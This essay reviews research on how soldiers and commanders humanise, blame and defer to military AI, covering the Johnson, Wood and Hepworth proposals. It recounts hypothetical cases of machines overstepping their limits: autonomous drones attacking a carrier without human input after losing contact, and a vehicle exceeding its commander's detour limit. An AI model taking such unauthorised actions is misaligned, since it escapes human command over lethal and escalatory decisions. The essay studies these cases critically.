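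In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (2024), Gall and Stanton tested how people blame AI teammates in a simple air-traffic game. The 31 participants guided aircraft past a danger zone with advice from six AI teammates. Three had human faces and greeted the player aloud, while three looked like machines and stayed silent. Each displayed a rank of one, two or three stars, and the player held two. After each of 24 rounds, players rated the teammate's blame for the team's performance on a seven-point scale.

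Overall, players did not blame human-like teammates significantly more or less than machine-like ones of the same rank. In hard rounds, however, a human appearance seemed to reduce blame for the one-star teammate, which was rated 0.73 points lower than its machine-like equivalent. Players also blamed the three-star human-like teammate 0.62 points more than the one-star version.

Gall and Stanton conclude that people accept more blame when they work with a low-ranking, human-like AI. However, players rated how much their teammate was to blame, so a low score does not show that they blamed themselves. The researchers also found no evidence that the stars changed how much each teammate seemed like a leader. They acknowledge that differences in the avatars' hair and eyes could have affected the results. With so few participants, the study is a weak test of the effects of military rank.

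An older experiment by Hinds and colleagues supports Johnson more directly. According to *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023), people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one when a task failed. Gall and Stanton add that participants felt less responsible when the robot was their supervisor than when it was a peer or subordinate. Scapegoating may therefore depend partly on whether the machine seems to be in charge.

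The drone-strike studies show that people will blame a machine but judge it differently from a person. Malle and colleagues first excluded everyone who had denied that the machine had moral agency. On a scale from 0 to 100, and after adjusting for overall differences between agents and between decisions, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, while the machines received 7.2 points less. A second study, with 549 people, found the same pattern for the AI, at 9.6 points each way. Participants thought that humans and machines had much the same duty to launch, so the researchers looked for a difference in how readily people excused them. They suggest that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, and so excuse the pilot for obeying and assign more blame for disobeying.

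A third study, with 556 people, gave this explanation tentative support. When the commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from more than 20 points to 8.5, although this change narrowly missed statistical significance. These results are from 2017, before most people had used conversational AI. They also provide little evidence about scapegoating, since participants rated only the agent that made the decision, not the people around it. The researchers did not vary how human the machine seemed.

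Joo's more recent work tests scapegoating directly, in civilian settings such as vaccine distribution and children's videos. In the first study, 180 people divided responsibility for an AI's wrongdoing between the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Those who saw more mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. Seeing feelings in the AI predicted blame more strongly than seeing the ability to plan. Two further experiments compared a plain AI with one that had a human name and hobbies.

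| How participants assigned blame | AI: humanised / plain | Company: humanised / plain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings from 1 to 7 (163 people) | 3.03 / 2.36 | 6.04 / 5.63 |
| Shares of a fixed 100% (101 people) | 10.2% / 5.8% | 23.2% / 29.5% |

Humanising the AI increased the blame it received both times. The company received less blame only when people had to divide a fixed 100% between the parties, so that any extra blame for the AI reduced someone else's share. When people could blame each party independently, the company and the programmer received slightly more blame if the AI was humanised, which is the direction Johnson suggested in 2024, but these increases were not statistically significant. The fixed-share result is also fragile. Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, and neither the AI's increase in blame nor the company's decrease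 would have been significant in the usual two-tailed test.

Joo's participants were judging other people's failures, but a soldier explaining their own failed strike has more to lose. Joo cites research by Dong and Bocian in which people who made decisions jointly with an AI took responsibility for good outcomes and shifted it to the AI for bad ones. Self-interest alone may explain this. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center included only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident doctors in an early round of Covid vaccinations, and its leaders blamed "very complex algorithms", although the software had no human-like features.

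People do not always accept or even offer that excuse. In February 2026 a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 156 people during a US-Israeli operation. Moffett reports that US officials blamed outdated targeting data, not a fault in the technology. A UN mission found that the strike was probably a war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

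### From humanised machines to dehumanised enemies

Johnson's argument about the enemy turns the psychology of anthropomorphism around. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People judge humans and non-humans on a single scale of humanness, so their view of machines is connected to their view of other people.
2. People see a mind in something when they want to understand it or need its company. When they lack those motives, they are more likely to dehumanise.
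3. Remote and autonomous weapons keep soldiers away from the enemy and give them great power over the enemy, so they have less reason to understand or empathise.
4. Meanwhile, soldiers form bonds with the machines on their own side.
5. They may then think these machines deserve more care than enemy humans, or dehumanise the enemy and excuse excessive violence.

Research on people supports the link between missing motives and dehumanisation. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026), a review of work on human-robot interaction, reports that people in power, who have less need to deal with others effectively, are more likely to treat subordinates as objects. The review also describes brain scans in which regions involved in social thought were less active when participants thought about homeless people.

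These findings do not show that humanising a machine makes anyone dehumanise a person. Under the same theory, a lonely, curious soldier would humanise both the robot and the prisoner. Johnson needs a further mechanism to explain why seeing more humanity in the machine would make soldiers see less in the enemy.

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, propose that people see an AI as more human when it seems able to understand and express emotions, but still think it has less of a mind than a real person. On their account, as people come to see AI and humans as more alike, they lower their view of humans towards their view of the machine. In the experiments, participants who saw robots as more emotionally capable attributed less humanity to other people and were more supportive of treating employees inhumanely. In a supplementary study, reported in the *Methodological Details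 Appendix*, people also gave less to charity after seeing AI agents that looked more human.

This is the best experimental support for Johnson's conclusion, but the effect works differently from his inversion and may not apply well to weapons. It came from emotional abilities, not intelligence alone, and few targeting systems display such abilities. It also weakened when the machine had abilities no human could have, because participants then contrasted people with it. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025), an account of the research, therefore advises companies to emphasise AI's non-human capabilities. Drones that see through smoke already have such a capability, so the effect may be weaker for them. Since the effect lowers people's view of humans in general, it gives no reason to expect soldiers to dehumanise the enemy more than their own comrades.

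Johnson himself gives evidence against the claim about distance. He notes that drone pilots often form deep emotional bonds with their targets, and that many suffer lasting mental health problems like those of soldiers in conventional combat. A pilot who spends days watching someone may learn a lot about that person's life, even from another continent. This evidence may apply less to newer systems, which automate some of the surveillance and can help generate more targets than anyone could get to know before approving a strike. Moffett reports that the US Maven system has helped generate more than 1,000 targets a day, and that the Israeli system Lavender produced a database of about 37,000 potential human targets.

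Such systems also illustrate another of Johnson's counterpoints, that processing people as data can dehumanise them without any anthropomorphism. A commander who sees a row in a database may never think about the person it refers to. Making the software less human-like would not help, because it can already be entirely impersonal.

### Machine teammates above human enemies

Experiments suggest that people can favour a robot on their own side over a human on the other. In *Our Robots, Our Team* (Fraune, 2020), 81 participants competed in teams of humans and robots. They generally preferred humans to robots, but favoured their own team so strongly that they treated its robots better than the opposing humans. They also responded to human-like robots more as they did to people.

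Johnson concedes in a footnote that all-human teams might also think their teammates deserve more protection than their enemies. He considers this less morally troubling than favouring a machine, since a machine is inanimate. He is right, because favouring a machine puts equipment ahead of a human life. But soldiers may favour machine teammates mainly out of ordinary group loyalty, with anthropomorphism adding little.

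*Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* reports four experiments that support this reading. The researchers arbitrarily assigned people to teams that competed in a reaction-time game. Participants felt more empathy for their own side and took more pleasure in the other side's misfortunes, whether the players were humans or robots. How human the robots looked did not affect the strength of this bias. Participants in these experiments and Fraune's never had to choose between a robot and a human life, so the stakes were far lower than those Johnson has in mind. But if the same loyalty operates in war, making a robot look less human would do little to stop soldiers from prioritising it over an enemy.

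## Decision support for commanders and Johnson's remedies

Johnson's 2023 article on anthropomorphism concerns soldiers who work beside physical machines, while his work on command deals with software that officers use on a screen and with decisions that could start or widen a war. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), published about two months before he submitted the 2023 article, Johnson argued that AI cannot reliably help commanders make sense of a strategic situation, let alone replace them.

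The OODA loop is the military theorist John Boyd's model of decision-making, in which people observe, orient, decide and act, then start again. Armies often take it as a reason to move faster than the enemy. Johnson puts more weight on orientation, in which people use their culture, experience and knowledge of the situation to interpret what they observe. Software can speed up observation, but this only leads to the wrong decision sooner if the commander misreads what the enemy wants.

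Johnson also expected that limiting AI to tactical tasks would do little to contain its strategic effects. The machine is supposed to predict and leave the judgement to a human, but a prediction that a ship is about to attack largely settles whether to fire on it, and the two roles are harder to keep separate when time is short.

### The AI commander problem

In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, written just over a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Johnson calls this the "AI commander" problem. He warns that if a military automates its decision-making loop, AI will become "a de facto strategic actor in war", perhaps without anyone intending it. In his book *The AI Commander*, Johnson also asks whether autonomous weapons will make strategic decisions in place of humans and so "become the owners of those decisions", according to the University of Aberdeen's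 *Dr James Johnson announces new book "The AI Commander"*.

This could happen through delegation, where the machine acts without human involvement, or through deference, where an officer formally decides but approves whatever the software recommends. Anthropomorphism matters mainly to deference. Johnson suggests that people who humanise a machine may rely on it instead of searching for information and cross-checking it themselves.

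Officers may resist a machine that openly gives orders. Hepworth and colleagues cite research by Lushenko and Sparrow in which American cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed robots than in teams directed by a machine. That reluctance offers limited protection, because people can defer to a machine even when nobody has said it is in charge.

Johnson uses a fictional war in 2027 to illustrate the problem. China invades Taiwan with stealth fighters and semi-autonomous drones called Little Dragons. A swarm of Chinese underwater drones signals to the Little Dragons that an American carrier group poses an imminent threat. The swarm is short of battery power and Chinese headquarters is out of range, so the Little Dragons decide, without human input, to engage. The carrier tries to lure the swarm away and destroy it, but the swarm overwhelms the carrier's defences and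 puts it out of action.

The Pentagon then sends a B-21 bomber to make a limited conventional strike on Yulin, the naval base that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. An AI co-pilot, affectionately known as R2-D2, uses a list of pre-approved targets to work out how to attack. China sees the strike as an attempt to undermine its nuclear deterrent. It strikes American forces in Japan and Guam and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea off Hawaii as a warning. Each side is trying to force the other to back down, but neither understands the other's signals.

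The story illustrates delegation to machines much better than deference to them. The two powers start fighting because drones act alone, and no commander gives in to bad advice from software. People then choose to bomb a base that houses nuclear submarines and to set off a nuclear weapon. R2-D2's nickname makes no difference to the plot. The scenario therefore supports Johnson's 2022 warning about tactical systems with strategic effects. To support the claim about humanised software, it would need an officer who had doubts, deferred to the machine anyway and was wrong to do so.

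In the same commentary, Johnson recommends extensive testing, limits on what AI may decide, clear protocols for different situations, and more research on fail-safes. He also suggests that human operators could approve any decision an AI system makes. That would have stopped the Little Dragons, but it would do less about deference, because an officer who defers to the AI will approve its decisions.

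### The 2026 framework for crises

*Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* examines decision-support systems, where the main danger is deference to the software. Johnson argues that these systems improve battlefield awareness and speed up operations, but can undermine moral agency through automation bias, anthropomorphism and over-reliance. An officer who approves a strike because the software ranked it highest has formally made a choice, but may never have asked whether the strike was right. An officer who treats the ranking as a wise colleague's judgement has even less reason to ask.

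Johnson proposes combining deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics. Suppose a system recommends destroying a missile launcher parked near a hospital. Under deontology, the ethics of duty, a commander would reject some options regardless of what they might achieve, such as an attack that the laws of war forbid. Under consequentialism, the commander would compare the likely results of the remaining options, including civilian deaths and the risk that the enemy will escalate. Under virtue ethics, the commander would act as a person of good character would, which might mean refusing to be hurried. Johnson wants designers and armed forces to build such considerations into the software and the way people use it, so that it supports human decisions without replacing them.

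Johnson also adapts exemplarism, the view that people learn to act well by studying those they admire. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's report of American missiles to be a false alarm, would be an obvious candidate. But Petrov had reasons for his doubt, and an officer who learned only that good people override computers would respond badly to a real warning. Anyone building such an example into software has to work out which of Petrov's reasons apply to other cases.

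In a June 2026 conference paper, Johnson lists more specific features: tiered ethical overrides, a log of dissent, ways to calibrate trust, and audit trails that let others reconstruct a decision. He also proposes measuring how transparent a system is, how often people override it, and how it affects them psychologically.

### From robots to maps and language models

*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief, says that armed forces increasingly use AI for decision support, and describes agency as something humans and machines share in varying proportions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that AI seldom replaces human decisions outright but takes over technical and tactical detail, which ideally leaves people more time for matters such as compliance with the laws of war. The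 Maven Smart System, which a small team operates, is closer to this description than to the image of a machine in command.

Most of the evidence behind Johnson's theory comes from robots with bodies. A display that marks suspected launchers on a map has no face, voice or gaze, so it does little to make officers think of a person. A language model does much more, since until recently only people could hold a conversation. Either might surprise its users and make them want an explanation. A need for company seems unlikely to make officers anthropomorphise either one, because they work among other people at a headquarters. The theory should therefore apply better to language models than to map displays, although people can defer to a map too.

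Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe how officers used a language model in a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked valid but did not account for limits on resources, and it shaped the team's thinking from then on. The team realised thirty minutes into play that the plan was flawed, but one member still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team changed course late and nearly lost the game as a result.

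This is the kind of deference Johnson fears, but it is weak evidence that anthropomorphism causes such deference. The player called Donovan a machine, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone saw it as a colleague. The team might have stuck to a first draft just as stubbornly if a junior officer had written it. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o was also more than a year old at the time, and newer models may not make the same mistake.

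In another exercise that month, student strategists did not defer to the AI when proposing an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's initial recommendation. Neither the students nor the AI mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator considered an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. One omission by one model cannot establish that, especially as the scenario did not mention Taiwan and the students also missed it. The omission does suggest that a team should not rely on software to notice what the team has overlooked.

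The machine in Wilcox and Metcalf's fictional opening scene is more human-like. An AI called ARGUS urges an officer, in a synthetic baritone, to fire on a drone swarm. It reports 98.7% confidence and gives her 60 seconds, while jamming stops her from checking with troops on the ground. ARGUS's week of seemingly flawless performance, the time limit and the lack of another source would influence her just as much if the words appeared as text, though the voice makes the scene more dramatic.

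There is less detail about why commanders accept a recommendation in real operations. The Minab school strike, which officials blamed on outdated data, does not establish that anyone deferred to AI.

### Johnson's remedies and the evidence for them

Johnson offered five possible measures in 2023 and added three safeguards in 2026. Each would break the argument at a different point.

| Measure | Year | Link it would break |
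|---|---|---|
| Design systems to monitor errors, bias, hostile interference and anthropomorphic risk, include human ethical principles, and keep people in the loop as fail-safes | 2023 | From a wrong output to a harmful act |
| Train for "meaningful human control" and shared vigilance | 2023 | From trust to unchecked acceptance |
| Educate combatants and support staff about anthropomorphism's benefits and risks | 2023 | From human-like cues to belief in a mind |
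| Regulate interfaces | 2023 | From use of the machine to groupthink, diffused responsibility and dehumanisation |
| Coordinate force structure with exercises, including exercises with poor communications | 2023 | From unfamiliarity to human explanations of what the machine does |
| Mandatory override mechanisms | 2026 | From a recommendation to action |
| Trust calibration systems | 2026 | From perceived competence to excessive trust |
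| Context-specific training | 2026 | From a good record in one setting to trust in another |

A human fail-safe helps only if the person can catch the machine's errors. In Holbrook's drone-strike experiments, the human was the last check, and random advice made the human's decisions worse. Monitoring software could help by flagging doubtful outputs, provided it does not fail under the same conditions as the system it monitors.

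The evidence for training is indirect, since the West Point study could not show that education made the cadets more careful. The wargame gives some reason to doubt that simple warnings work. The organisers had initially discouraged the team from using AI because of results from earlier experiments, but the players turned to it as soon as they could. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before they put it to an AI, and that in their own training they make models fail so that they see the limits for themselves. Either habit would give an officer something to compare an AI's recommendation with. Training for particular contexts also makes sense, because a system that has done well elsewhere can fail in new terrain.

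Education about anthropomorphism targets the first step in Johnson's argument. If Cappuccio and his colleagues are right, it may change what soldiers say about a machine more than how they react to it. Exercises could change those reactions, because soldiers would learn from experience how a machine behaves. Soldiers would also see what it does when the radio link fails, the situation that starts the war in Johnson's scenario.

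The effect of regulating interfaces depends on what the rules cover. A ban on human faces might achieve little, since the humanoid had only a small effect in the drone-strike experiments. Requiring that operators be able to see the evidence behind a recommendation looks more promising, as the West Point results suggest. Interface rules might also address dehumanisation, for instance by requiring a targeting display to show who else lives in a building.

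Trust calibration has somewhat better support. Hepworth and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which a robot's performance and attributes affected trust more than human or environmental factors did. This suggests that telling users how well a system performs could help, though in the West Point study only the cadets paid much attention to such information. A confidence score can also mislead. ARGUS's score of 98.7% would be useful only if the system were right about 98.7% of the time in conditions like those the officer faced.

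Override mechanisms guarantee that people can refuse a recommendation, but the wargame team could have dropped its plan at any time. Measuring how often people use an override, as Johnson proposes, would help, but the figure is hard to interpret. If two officers each review the same 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them bad, one might override exactly those 50 while the other overrides 50 good ones and approves all the bad ones. Both would have an override rate of 5%. An army could distinguish between them by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many each officer catches. A log of dissent would also record people's reasons for objecting, and would make it harder for a commander to blame the software later if a subordinate had objected.

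### Machines that read intentions

Some of Johnson's recommendations could make machines seem more human. He wrote in a 2023 article that AI agents must correctly identify human intentions and "relate to them", and that designers should incorporate "human" ethical principles. Yet the same article warns against describing machines as ethical. His European Leadership Network commentary adds that trying to give AI a conscience may spread moral responsibility to technology and smooth over moral tensions without resolving them.

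Johnson's distinction between ethical machines and ethical use makes these positions compatible. His 2026 conference paper also builds on the philosopher James Moor's hierarchy of ethical agents, which separates machines that designers have made safe, machines that can reason with explicit moral rules, and full ethical agents such as adult humans, who have consciousness and free will. A decision-support system could check options against a list of duties without being close to a full ethical agent.

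Its users may forget that. Software that anticipates what a commander wants, and then discusses duty and the example of admired officers, gives the sort of cues that Johnson expects will lead people to humanise it. But software that predicts intentions well should also surprise people less, which should weaken the tendency. The theory does not predict which effect would be stronger.

In 2023 Johnson objected to human terms that obscure how AI works, but in 2026 he calls decision-support systems "active participants" and "shared cognitive entities". He means that software influences how people think, which is also true of a paper map. Designers could present moral limits more plainly. For example, a screen could read "Blocked by rule 14: no strikes within 500 metres of a hospital", followed by the name of the officer who approved the rule and can answer for it.

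### Handlers and commanders

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers treat an AI system much as a handler treats a military dog. Handlers cannot see into a dog's mind, and even a well-trained dog may act unpredictably, but they can rely on it because they have worked with it long enough to sense when something is wrong. Wood thinks this familiarity matters more than explanations from the software, which can create a false sense of security. Soldiers would therefore help train their AI systems, try to trick or break them, deploy with them and help diagnose faults. The handler would decide when to let a system act on its own and would be responsible for what it did.

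Wood cites Johnson on people's tendency to humanise machines, but wants to use part of that tendency. Wood argues that handlers should view the system as a collaborator, whether or not it really is an agent, because people who see it as a simple tool may forget that it can behave unexpectedly. Johnson worries that attributing a mind to a machine makes soldiers complacent, whereas Wood expects a limited version of the same attitude to make them watchful. Comparing the system to a dog may help here, since people don't expect a dog to know the laws of war.

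Wood worries about attachment like that of the bomb-disposal teams. One suggested solution is to pair soldiers with a program that technicians load into a vehicle, so that soldiers can lose the vehicle without losing their partner. This might save lives, but it could deepen attachment to the program, and soldiers might resent an update that changed how it behaved. Wood has not tested the approach and accepts that comparing AI to familiar animals could lead people to trust it too much.

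Handling also suits drones and vehicles better than advice in a crisis, because a handler can learn from hundreds of runs with quick results. Real nuclear crises are too rare for commanders to learn this way.

Johnson's 2023 measures include training for "meaningful human control", which Hepworth and colleagues define as direct oversight by a person who can intervene. They consider such control unworkable when communications fail or events move too fast. Their alternative, "meaningful human command", starts from the way armies already delegate. A commander sets the aim and the limits, and the machine works out how to achieve the aim within them.

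Hepworth and colleagues treat anthropomorphism as an unresolved problem that greater autonomy could make worse. In one example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its software gives extra weight to familiar data. The soldiers could easily conclude that it has grown fond of the sergeant. Hepworth and colleagues would also give robots the equivalent of a rank, "not to anthropomorphise them" but to show what they are suitable for and where they fit in the flow of information. Soldiers might miss that distinction, because a rank normally belongs to a person. A plain label listing the tasks a robot may perform would avoid the problem.

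Hepworth and colleagues' main example is a fictional vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to report any deviation that would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a 7% detour. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves it afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success for delegated command. Johnson's Little Dragons are in a similar position when they lose contact with headquarters and attack. A commander who delegates to a machine therefore has to specify in advance which limits it may exceed when the radio fails and which it must never exceed.
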